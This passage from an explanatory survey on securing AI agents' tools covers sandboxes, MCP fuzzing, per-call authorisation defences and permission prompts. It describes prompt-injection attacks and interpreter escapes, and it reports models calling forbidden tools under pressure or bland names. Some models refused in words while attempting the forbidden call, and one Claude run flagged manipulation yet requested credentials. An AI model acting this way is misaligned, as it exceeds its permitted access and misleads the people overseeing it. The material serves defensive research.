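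Schneider and colleagues propose checking the whole set of tools before a session starts. Each tool gets a policy that states, for example, how sensitive its data is and which parts of the network it may use. The strictest rule in any policy then applies to the whole session, so adding a tool can only tighten the limits. They show that checking tools in pairs isn't enough, because every pair among three tools can share a permitted part of the network even when no part is open to all three.

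This approach can block a lot of useful work by stopping an agent from combining its tools. In a test catalogue with 16 policies, the default setting refused 79% of pairs and 96% of triples, while a looser setting refused 43% and 61%. These figures depend on the policies that Schneider and colleagues wrote.

Limits can also be attached to the data. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attach a list of permitted uses to every value that passes between tools. When a tool combines several values, the result keeps only the uses that all of them allowed. Applied to code, this would mean that if the agent may not run text from a stranger's web page, it still may not run that text after saving it to a file. However, Jiang and colleagues claim protection only for data whose movements their software can observe. A raw shell can save a file and run it within a single call, so it would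 probably defeat the scheme.

### Three ways to narrow a tool

The Git repairs checked a value or removed a tool. More generally, developers narrow a primitive in three ways, from weakest to strongest:

| Method | What a reviewer has to establish | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Every route to every harmful effect is on the list | Someone finds a route that isn't |
| Allowlist of syntax | No combination of permitted features causes harm | A permitted feature does more than its name suggests |
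| Fixed operations, no interpreter | What each operation does | An operation is broader than the job requires |

The amount of work in the middle column is the main reason for this ranking.

The length of a syntax allowlist depends on how much of the language the tool needs. The repaired hotel filter in Semantic Kernel needs little more than comparisons, so its developers could keep the list short. An agent that writes general Python needs loops, function calls and libraries, and a reviewer can't realistically check every combination.

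It also matters whether the tool checks the text of an argument or what the text does. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in LlamaIndex, where the model wrote SQL and the database program SQLite ran it. An attacker could use the SQL command that attaches another database file to create files anywhere. When Ma and colleagues asked an AI agent to repair the code, the agent blocked the dangerous keywords, but this also blocked harmless queries with a word like "attach" in a name.

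LlamaIndex's developers had used a better fix. After parsing a query, SQLite can let the application allow or refuse each action before it runs, so they refused attempts to attach a database and allowed ordinary reads. This still relies partly on a list of refusals, but a developer can read through SQLite's fixed set of action types, while nobody can list every text that might cause harm.

### Restricted Python

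Programmers were trying to run untrusted Python code safely long before language models existed. Victor Stinner, one of Python's developers, worked for three years on pysandbox, which ran such code inside an ordinary Python process and limited what the code could use. It combined two of the methods above, an allowlist for Python's built-in functions and a blocklist for the attributes of objects (Stinner 2011, *Python jails*).

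People found the first flaw three months after the June 2010 release, and another just after Stinner had fixed it. More followed seven months later. In 2013 a security contest targeted pysandbox, and within a day the contestants had found two more:

- A permitted function for compiling code could reveal a file's contents through its error messages, so the allowlist had included something more powerful than it looked.
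- Some attributes of error records led from the untrusted code back to the trusted program, and the blocklist had left them out.

Stinner fixed both, then gave up on the sandbox. In *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013), he called it "broken by design" because a single bug anywhere in Python could defeat it, and two of Python's main source folders alone held more than 126,000 lines of C. The protections had also made the sandbox nearly useless, since programs couldn't even delete an item from a dictionary, one of Python's most common data structures. He advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. In a reply with the same title, Coghlan (2013), another Python developer, said he trusted only operating-system sandboxes, and those only slightly.

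smolagents, an agent framework from the AI company Hugging Face, has since tried something more careful. Its model writes Python, and by default a purpose-built interpreter runs it on the developer's own machine. The interpreter handles the code one operation at a time and refuses any operation that its authors haven't defined. It also has an allowlist of libraries, with 11 by default, mostly for mathematics, text and dates.

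Developers can add libraries to the list, and Hugging Face's own course, which has had more than 100,000 sign-ups, showed them how. Williams (2025) points out in *Autonomous AI Agents*, an article for the security company NCC Group, that the course's example permitted pandas and NumPy, two popular data libraries that can read and write files. A developer who permits them so that the agent can calculate averages therefore also lets it change files, possibly including the agent's own program. In his tests, models sometimes did read and write files this way, though not reliably.

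The flaw arises because the allowlist lists libraries, while the danger comes from individual functions inside them. Williams recommends keeping the default list and writing a specific tool for each outside task. For an agent that analyses sales, this could be a function that loads one table and returns its rows. He also recommends a container or a remote sandbox for any real product.

Keeping the default list wasn't always enough either. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* records that in smolagents 1.14.0, code could use permitted modules and functions to escape the interpreter and run arbitrary code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* lists another code-injection flaw from 2026, caused by an incomplete fix for an earlier one. This looks a lot like the history of pysandbox, though smolagents relies much more on allowlists.

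Hugging Face has changed its description of the interpreter accordingly. An earlier version of its *Secure code execution* called it "more secure" than ordinary Python, though "not watertight". The current reference page, *Python code executors*, says, "It is not a security sandbox", and directs developers with untrusted code to a remote sandbox.

A developer can restrict what general code does from outside it. PyPy, an alternative version of Python, has a mode in which untrusted code runs in a separate process that can't read or write anything itself. The process sends each request to an outer program, which either carries it out or blocks it. The code can still perform any calculation, but it can affect files and networks only through operations that the outer program's developer chose. A reviewer has to check those operations and the barrier around the process, but can ignore most of Python.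 Cloudflare's bindings work on much the same principle.

### How often tools fail

In the largest hands-on test, *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, October 2026) found 253 flaws affecting 343 tools in 118 MCP servers.

The study started with 13,875 records in a public collection. Removing duplicates, projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars, and projects not written in Python or JavaScript left 1,847. Most of these then dropped out, often because they wouldn't install or needed a login, and only 273 servers had a tool that worked. These servers contain 3,405 tools, but only about 1,500 ran during a typical test. The finding that 43% of servers had at least one flaw therefore applies only to the working servers.

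ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it many generated inputs. It infers what each argument means from the tool definition, then sends hostile values straight to the tool for a minute. If an argument should be a file in the project folder, for example, ToFu checks whether the tool opened a file somewhere else. The calls don't go through a model, so the test measures what the tool accepts, not how easily someone could trick an agent. ToFu raised 508 alarms, and the researchers removed 103 false ones and 152 duplicates by hand.

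Very few of the confirmed flaws let an attacker run commands. A different study, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), sorted 53 known flaws in MCP servers and found nearly the opposite.

| Type of flaw | Found by ToFu | Among the 53 known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Running a command or code | 3 | 29 |
| Reaching files outside the permitted folder | 64 | 9 |
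| Making the server contact an address it shouldn't | 7 | 3 |
| Returning hostile text unchanged in the output | 115 | 0 |
| Writing hostile text into a log | 58 | 0 |
| Other | 6 | 12 |

The difference probably comes from how each team collected its cases. Researchers are more likely to report a flaw that lets an attacker run commands than one that puts a misleading line in a log, so known flaws tend to be serious. ToFu counted everything its checks could detect. Someone who quotes only one of these studies could claim that command execution accounts for either 1% or 55% of the flaws in MCP servers.

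ToFu's count also leaves out tools that run code on purpose, because Ananto and colleagues decided that a script runner isn't faulty for running scripts. VIPER-MCP, another testing program, confirmed attacks on four such tools in servers where ToFu reported nothing. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but a Python runner with no flaws can still do everything the primitive can. Such primitives are common. Nearly a third of the projects that Ananto and colleagues scanned contained a call that starts another program, and about a quarter contained one that evaluates code, although a model's arguments won't reach all of these calls.

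The 273 servers probably contain more than 253 flaws. Many tools failed at login before their main code ran. The totals from three repeat runs were within about 2% of each other, but the individual flaws varied, which suggests that each one-minute test misses some.

Ma and colleagues started with 230 open-source AI components from a site that pays for reports of flaws, and found 2,888 public records about them in three databases. Five researchers then read the records and kept 116 for a dataset called LiLCVE. In 75 of these cases, an attacker can exploit the flaw without using the language model, for example because an ordinary web request can reach the faulty code.

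The other 41 flaws require the model to take part. In 20 of these, the software ran code or an expression that the model had written, and in seven more it ran a database query. This is good evidence that running a model's output is a common cause of serious flaws in AI software. It doesn't show how common such flaws are among tools, because Ma and colleagues had no count of the tools without them. Developers changed a median of 43 lines to repair these 41 flaws, against 14 for the other 75, so narrowing a tool after release may take more work than an ordinary security fix.

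Agents can also write their own tools. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could build a tool for something harmless, such as unpacking an archive. The second task was similar but carried a security risk, such as unpacking an archive that might place files outside the chosen folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent had acted safely.

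Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is the highest rate for any single model. About 35% of cases were unsafe because the tool itself was faulty, and the other 31% because the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. Only the 35% concerns what the tool's arguments can do.

Shao and colleagues built every case around a known type of flaw, so the unsafe rate in everyday use could be much lower. Gemini was also one of the eight models, and it gave itself the lowest unsafe rate, 56%. All eight models are old, and newer ones may write safer tools. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool before saving it and checking it again before reuse, but they didn't test this.

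Nobody has examined most of the tools that exist. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces, many of which are probably near copies. ToFu's 3,405 tools are about 0.26% of that number. *Agent Smith in Action* automatically scanned 90,200 tools and reported 27,123 possible problems. Its researchers checked 150 of these and confirmed 124, but that rate applies to the rest only if the 150 were typical.

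### Why these counts can't show that wrapping adds risk

These numbers count faulty wrappers but don't show what the same developers would have used otherwise, so they don't prove that wrapping code execution makes it more dangerous.

Suppose 100 teams each release a `search_logs` tool, and a scan finds the flaw in build (b) in 20 of them. That count doesn't show whether the tools made the agents safer, because that depends on what the agents could run before. If the tool replaced a raw shell in all 100 cases, 80 agents are now safer and 20 are no worse off. If none of the agents could run code before, 20 of them now can.

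Flaw counts can make a raw shell look better than a wrapper. A shell that runs every command works as designed, so ToFu would report no command-injection flaw in it. If a team replaced the shell with a log search tool that could read one folder it shouldn't, the count would rise from zero to one, even though the new tool can do far less than the shell.

For the same reason, supporters of wrapping can't cite ToFu's three command-injection flaws as proof that wrappers work. Many of the tools without such a flaw may never have wrapped a primitive.

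None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give the same agents the same tasks and attacks under three conditions: no code execution, a raw shell, and a wrapped tool with the shell removed. It would count the harmful effects and completed tasks in each condition.

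## Whether each call is authorised, or only the tool

A tool far more limited than a shell can still do harm when called with an ordinary argument. If a shop's `issue_refund` tool takes a payment number, an amount and a destination account, an attacker who can choose the account can take the money. Preventing this requires per-call authorisation, which checks each call and its argument values before the tool runs.

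### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of this problem, from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there.

Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

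Checking the file name would have been a poor fix, because customers had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories, and some had legitimate access to the compiler's own directory. Blocking the billing file by name would have left the other sensitive files exposed.

Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler used the company's permission to write statistics and was supposed to use the customer's to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which permission the operating system should apply to each write. The code was correct until the company gave the compiler the extra permission.

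Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, values that identify an object and authorise their holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for one output file, and the compiler would already hold another for the statistics file. A customer who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not give it to the compiler as the output file.

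Saltzer and Schroeder had already given the general rule, complete mediation, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They add that the rule requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Tymshare's operating system checked the access against the compiler's authority when it should have checked it against the customer's.

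Authorising each call is harder with an agent than with the compiler, whose programmers knew which line of code wrote the customer's output. An agent's dispatch code can't determine whether the user or a stranger's email prompted a request. The payment key belongs to the shop, so the payment system accepts it whoever prompted the refund. The evidence about who may do what has to come from outside the model, for instance from the login session or rules the shop wrote in advance.

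The same problem can arise without an attacker. Suppose `search_logs` accepts the folders `web`, `mail` and `billing`, and the agent program's account can read all three. If a support worker who has no access to billing data asks for a billing count, `billing` passes both the schema and the wrapper's allowlist. To block the call, the wrapper has to check that worker's own permissions.

### What agent frameworks check by default

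Choosing which tools to show the model determines whether the agent can issue refunds at all, but not whether it may issue a particular refund to a particular account. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined whether three widely used code bases check that a specific call is authorised before they run a tool.

LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, looks up the requested tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same. The payments company Stripe offers a toolkit that lets developers choose which actions to permit and restrict what the access key can do. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, customer and payment the model chooses. By default, none of the three checks whether the argument values are authorised.

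Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with real LangChain tools connected to an imitation shop. The test simulated a hijacked model's output with a fixed request to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal dispatch code made the change.

The audit covers particular versions of public code, but not any checks on Stripe's own servers. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call the results vulnerabilities, because the frameworks are designed to leave the authorisation of each call to the developers who use them. That is reasonable, since the people who write LangChain can't know which accounts belong to a shop. But a framework could refuse to run a tool that moves money until the developer had supplied a rule for its arguments. Developers can add human approval to LangChain and LlamaIndex, but those who forget get no protection.

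How much this matters depends partly on how often models request something unauthorised. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. These rates count attempts in a test environment, so they don't measure how often a real attack would succeed.

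Individual models varied widely around the averages. GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, attempted the action every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, and both groups had some models with high rates. The comparison has no confidence interval, and one person wrote all the attacks. A separate test suggests that the wording of an attack matters a lot. Mistral Large attempted the forbidden action in under 3% of cases when the instruction was crude and in 46% when it seemed part of the task, so a low score on one set of attacks is a poor reason to skip the check.

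### ScopeGate's checks

Mellafe Zuvic's own repair, ScopeGate, is a piece of ordinary code between the model and the tools. For a refund, it works through these steps in order:

1. Scope: the shop's policy has to list the tool.
2. Authorisation: every restricted argument, such as the destination account, has to be on its allowlist.
3. Money ceiling: the amount has to be a finite number between zero and the limit.
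4. Idempotency: trusted code has to supply a key that lets the payment system recognise a repeated request and ignore it.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate refuses any call that hasn't passed all the earlier checks, and treats an error as a refusal.

The policy must not come from a model, even indirectly. If the model could add accounts to the allowlist, a planted instruction could make it add the attacker's account.

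An early version had a flaw in the money check. Computers have a special value called NaN ("not a number") for the results of impossible calculations, and any test of whether NaN is greater than something returns false. A check that refuses amounts above the ceiling therefore lets NaN through:

```python
# Flawed: refuses only what it recognises as too large
if amount > ceiling:
    refuse()

# Repaired: refuses anything that isn't a number in range
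if not (isfinite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= ceiling):
    refuse()
```

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the repaired form in 1975, when they advised basing access on permission and refusing everything else.

The repaired ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorised calls in a prepared set, including some with disguised account names or malformed amounts. Mellafe Zuvic then let the model GLM-5.2 attack it for 40 rounds and see the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the model's unauthorised requests. In another test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

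Ten calls are far too few to estimate how much honest work ScopeGate would block in a real shop. The attacks tested whether the code enforces its policy, not whether a shop would write a good one. The published algorithm checks each argument against a separate list, so it can accept a bad combination of individually allowed values. For example, if Ana's payment and Ben's account are both on their lists, it allows a refund of Ana's payment to Ben's account. The shop can prevent this by removing the account argument and having the refund function look up the account that made the payment. The ceiling also applies to each call separately, so the shop still needs a daily limit elsewhere.

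### Values that depend on the task

A fixed allowlist works for payout accounts, which rarely change. It works much less well for an email assistant, because the user may want to write to anyone. Whether a message to a new address is an attack depends on whether the request came from the user or from a stranger's email.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a new policy for each task. A language model reads the user's request and proposes rules about tools and argument values. Ordinary code then blocks every call that no rule allows. In the main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Carrying out the list means summarising recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent then needs more tools.

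An attacker's instruction would also arrive in an email and ask for more tools. Progent therefore checks whether each proposed policy is wider than the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is no wider when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent uses a solver, a program for deciding logical questions, to test whether a new policy is narrower than the current one for all possible argument values. It applies narrower policies automatically and sends wider ones for approval. For instance, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent can restrict messages to that name without asking anybody.

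Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while reading planted instructions. With Progent, the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without it. On ASB, another benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

In those tests, Progent approved every wider policy automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore couldn't stop anything, and the low rates depended on the policy-writing model not proposing harmful rules. When a person reviewed the policies, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes widened the policy, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to read.

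AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also tracks where values came from. The developer marks sources as trusted, such as the user's request, or untrusted, such as the body of an email. The developer also marks sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. AgentCap refuses a payment if the recipient's account appeared only in untrusted text.

If a call passes this and several other checks, AgentCap issues a signed token for it, and a separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. In the example policy for bank transfers, a token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. By default, an agent can no longer change anything after two refused calls and loses all its permissions after three.

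The check on sources can block ordinary work. If a user says "pay the invoice in my inbox", the right account number may appear only in the email. AgentCap will refuse the payment unless the developer marks that field as trusted, but then a forged invoice would pass the check too. The user could confirm the account number, or the program could compare it with a supplier list.

Two other systems use sources in a similar way. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) plans the agent's steps from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later can't change the plan. PACE (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records how data flows between calls and checks each call's effects against permissions derived from the user's request. The table gives results for AgentDojo, where attack success means the agent carried out the attacker's action.

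| Defence | Who tested it | Agent's model | Attack success without and with the defence | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | GPT-4o | 45.6% to 5.1% | Down 3.1 points |
| AgentCap | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0% | Down 7.2 points |
| Progent | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | GPT-4o | 45.6% to about 5% | Down about 13 points |
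| PACE | Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% to 8.1% | Down 1.7 points |
| CaMeL | Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% to 36.1% | Down 16.8 points |

The last two rows cover only the most successful group of attacks, so they aren't comparable with the first three. Each team also scored its own system above its rivals', which is a reason for caution. Progent's rate was about five times as high in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's test as in its developers' test, although the two teams ran slightly different sets of attacks.

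The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o under AgentCap either changed only the agent's written answer or used arguments and fields that the policy had failed to mark. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the benchmark's own tools and task descriptions, but a company can't list its users' future tasks in the same way. They ran each test once and didn't try attackers who adapt to the defence. Li and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on a small scale, and these succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the unprotected agent and in none against PACE.

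PACE's mathematical guarantee applies to a stricter version than the one Li and colleagues tested. The tested version can restore a call that the data-flow check blocked, if the check on effects accepts it. This may be useful because the data-flow check greatly reduces how much an agent can do. In a further experiment on a sample of AgentDojo cases, each check alone stopped every attack, but the data-flow check cut the share of tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the check on effects cut it only to 64.6%. Almost everything a useful agent does depends on something it has read, so a rule against acting on untrusted data probably blocks most of its work. Checking whether the user authorised the effect is much less restrictive.

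### When the argument is a program

All these checks work best on arguments such as an account, an amount or an address. If the log agent has a tool that runs Python, the tool's only argument is a whole script. Nobody can list the acceptable scripts in advance, because the agent may write a different one for every question. Knowing that the model wrote a script after reading an untrusted log doesn't help much either, since that is true of most scripts it will write.

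Complete mediation suggests a better check, because it governs access to objects. A refund call affects one payment, so authorising the call is close to authorising the access. But a script can open a thousand files in one call, so the system has to check each file as the script opens it. The developer can authorise the files, network addresses and other objects that the script may reach, without having to authorise the script's text.

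Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, treats shell text, SQL and generated code as "effect-bearing" arguments and describes a system that authorises their exact effect rather than their text. This works well for code patches, because a program can determine which lines of which files will change before anyone applies the patch. It works much less well for general shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict.

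*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents a way to authorise commands and file paths for coding agents. Before the agent reads any files, a model proposes the permissions the task will need, using the developer's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code checks the proposal and fixes it as the upper limit on the agent's permissions. When the main agent gives part of the job to a helper agent, the helper receives only the permissions for that part. For example, the helper that runs the tests can't edit the program, so an instruction planted in the test output can't make it do so.

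An experiment compared this system, CapScope, with three simpler arrangements on five small Python repairs, with 75 runs for each arrangement. The test included a planted instruction to run a program or change a file that the repair didn't require.

| Rules for the agents | Runs in which the attack took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed blocklist | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
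| One allowlist for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The blocklist made almost no difference, because it covered obviously dangerous commands and the attacks used ordinary ones. The shared allowlist had to let every agent edit the program because one of them needed to. CapScope stopped most of the remaining attacks without losing any more repairs, though it took longer, partly because agents kept retrying refused calls. Bouras and colleagues used only one model, and larger jobs might need permissions that nobody could predict from a list of file names.

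CapScope's command rules don't control what a permitted program does once it starts, which matters for any code-running tool. An agent that repairs Python will usually need permission to run `pytest`, a program that runs a project's tests. `pytest` also loads the project's own code, so anybody who can change that code can run whatever they like through a permitted command. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that a sandbox is still necessary. The sandbox has to limit what the code can reach after CapScope allows `pytest` to start.

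Hardy's capabilities offer a way to build such limits into the program itself. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the model write its code in Scala, a programming language whose compiler can track which capabilities each piece of code uses. For a script that counts log lines, the developer could provide an object that opens files in only one folder. If the script also tried to contact a website without a network capability, the compiler would reject it before it ran. The developer can then accept any script that compiles, even if it looks strange. Cloudflare's bindings for Code Mode apply the same idea while the code runs.

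The compiler can also stop a script from leaking data it is allowed to read. TACIT puts secret documents in a container that passes its contents only to functions that hold no capabilities. Such a function can compare two contracts, but it can't write them to a file or send them anywhere, and its result stays in a container too. This stops an agent from reading a secret with one permission and sending it out with another, which CapScope does not prevent.

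*LACUNA* (2026) applies a similar idea to programs in which a developer leaves a gap for the model to fill with code. The model's code can use only the capabilities available at that point in the program. *L3M* (2026) applies it to agents that write their own tools. A new tool can reach only what the agent that wrote it could already reach, so an agent can't gain authority by writing one.

Odersky and colleagues report that agents wrote code under these rules with no significant loss in performance. Like the restricted versions of Python, though, the approach depends on blocking every way around the rules. Ordinary Scala has features that let code hide which capabilities it uses, so TACIT bans them, but a mistake in the compiler or the trusted library could still let code break the rules. The compiler checks only the Scala script, so if the developer gives that script a capability to start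 a shell, its shell commands still need a sandbox.

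## Whether models and people judge a named tool better than the code behind it

Rules in ordinary code can't settle every call. For the rest, the model decides whether to make the call, and a person may decide whether to allow it. Supporters of wrapping think a clear name helps with both decisions. Suppose an agent is running out of disk space and wants to remove old backups. Most people would understand a request to run `delete_backup`, but a script might look like this:

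```python
for path in folder.glob("*"):
    if path.stat().st_mtime < cutoff:
        path.unlink()
```

A reviewer has to know that `unlink` deletes a file, and then find out what `folder` and `cutoff` contain.

Critics reply that a name can hide what will run. If this loop implements `delete_backup`, one call could delete every backup the company has, although the name suggests it deletes only one. Builds (b) and (c) of the log search also look almost the same from outside, though only (b) starts a shell. Reading a name more carefully can't reveal what it hides, but experiments can test how well models and people judge a tool when its name is accurate.

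### Refusing in words and refusing to act

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly by rewarding refusals in text. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether those refusals carry over to tool calls. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mock tools for work in fields such as finance, law and server administration. The tool descriptions stated that the tools accessed sensitive data. Most of the 17,420 test runs included a request the model should refuse. Ordinary code checked whether the model attempted a forbidden call.

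When the standing instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Claude's rate was 7.2%. When the instructions told the models to verify that each action was authorised, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final reply, which came after the calls. A model may have fetched the data and then declined to pass it on. Declining at that point could still protect private records, but it would be too late if the call had deleted a file. Claude's low rates come partly from avoiding tools, since it made no tool call in 74% of runs under neutral instructions. In runs where it did use a tool, each of the six models attempted something forbidden at least 76% of the time.

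In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt at manipulation. It then requested four secret credentials anyway, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. Those controls existed and blocked the calls, but the frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited don't authorise individual calls by default. A single run can't show how common this reasoning is, but it suggests that wrapping a dangerous function could make a model less cautious about it.

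In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful requests to eight open-weight models, moving from chat to tool use in stages to find out when refusals start to disappear. The averages below give each model equal weight.

| What the model received with the request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions to answer in text | 92% |
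| Instructions to act as an agent, but no tools | 94% |
| Tools, but instructions to answer in text | 69% or 77%, depending on the system message |
| Tools and instructions to call one | 53% |

Every model's refusal rate fell between the first stage and the last, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Much of the drop came before anyone told the models to use a tool. Rodríguez and colleagues could still detect from the models' internal activity that a request was harmful, but with tools present the models refused only when that signal was much stronger than without tools.

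The obvious fix is to train and test models on their tool calls as well as their replies. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found that training on text alone reduced harmful calls in some models but didn't eliminate them. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, strengthened the internal signal associated with refusal. Strengthening it enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls also suppressed ordinary tool use or damaged the models' output.

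Cartagena and Teixeira used ordinary code to block forbidden calls. The models still attempted those calls about as often as before, but under neutral instructions the share of runs that leaked personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points.

These studies all compare tool calls with conversation. They show that a developer can't assume a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation will also act safely, but they can't show that models judge a named tool less reliably than a script, because writing and running a script is also a form of action.

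### The same tool under another name

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests the question more directly by changing only the tool's name. In each scenario, the agent has two tools that could finish its task. The instructions forbid one of them and explain the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about the unfinished task. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent calls the forbidden tool.

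In one scenario, the researchers renamed `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` to `enable_direct_log_access_mode` but kept the function and warnings the same. Across the benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios when its name was alarming and in 59.3% when its name was harmless. Other models' scores also rose, but o4-mini was among the most sensitive to names, and newer models may react differently.

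Both sides can use this result. An accurate name helped the model refuse, as supporters of wrapping would expect. But critics can point out that a bland name removed much of that benefit, even though the model could read an explicit warning. Developers usually choose bland names, and the earlier worry that these names mislead developers seems to apply to models too.

Naming a tool after its most serious effect, as in `delete_all_old_backups`, is therefore an easy improvement. It isn't enough by itself, because even with alarming names the models used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average.

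### Harmful requests as prose and as code

Ba, Li and Li (2026), in *CIBER*, compared prose with code but didn't test named tools. They tested six models in two programs that let a model write and run code. They took 25 risky scenarios from RedCode, a 2024 benchmark for coding agents, and expressed each as a plain instruction, a step-by-step description of a program, and the program itself. They checked the container for actual changes, so an attack still counted as successful if the agent apologised but ran the code anyway.

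| Form of the request | Attack succeeded | Agent refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the code | 62.5% | 8.4% | 29.1% |
| Plain instruction | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Code | 48.4% | 14.0% | 37.6% |

This suggests that models are less likely to refuse a harmful act when someone describes it in words than when they supply the code. If the same is true of tools, a model might use a tool described as "tidies up old files" even though it would have refused to run the script behind it.

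The step-by-step description succeeded more often than the plain instruction, which leaves out the most detail, so abstraction alone doesn't explain the pattern. Refusals account for only 5.6 of the 14.1 points between descriptions and code. The other 8.5 points come from runs in which the agent neither refused nor completed the attack.

Part of the difference arises outside the model, because one of the two programs scans code for forbidden features before running it. In the simplest type of attack, this program rejected about 37.5% of requests that contained code and 14.6% of those that described it. Two models were also exceptions to the pattern in this type of attack. GPT-3.5-Turbo was most vulnerable to explicit code, which succeeded 90% of the time, and GPT-5-mini refused code less often than plain instructions.

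CIBER isn't a direct test of wrappers. Ba and colleagues varied how the attacker phrased the request, but the agent could still run general code in every case. With a wrapper like `delete_backup`, the model would instead select a fixed function and fill in its arguments.

### How people answer permission prompts

Wrappers give developers a natural place to ask for approval, but asking helps only if people notice when something is wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with about 93% in the company's earlier account. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

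In an experiment described in the same article, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

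Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers risked less than people working on their own projects. The decline within sessions still fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. Because every dangerous prompt contained a raw command, we can't tell from the study whether people would have noticed a call to `delete_backup`.

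Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This may be only weak evidence that people spot danger more easily in high-level descriptions, such as plans, than in commands, because people can also reject a plan when they would simply do the job another way.

Raw commands can be just as opaque as tool names. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative because they showed commands instead of their effects on files. One prompt was for `python3 setup.py`. Approving this routine-looking command authorises whatever code is in the file, but the user sees the script's name, much as they would see a tool's name.

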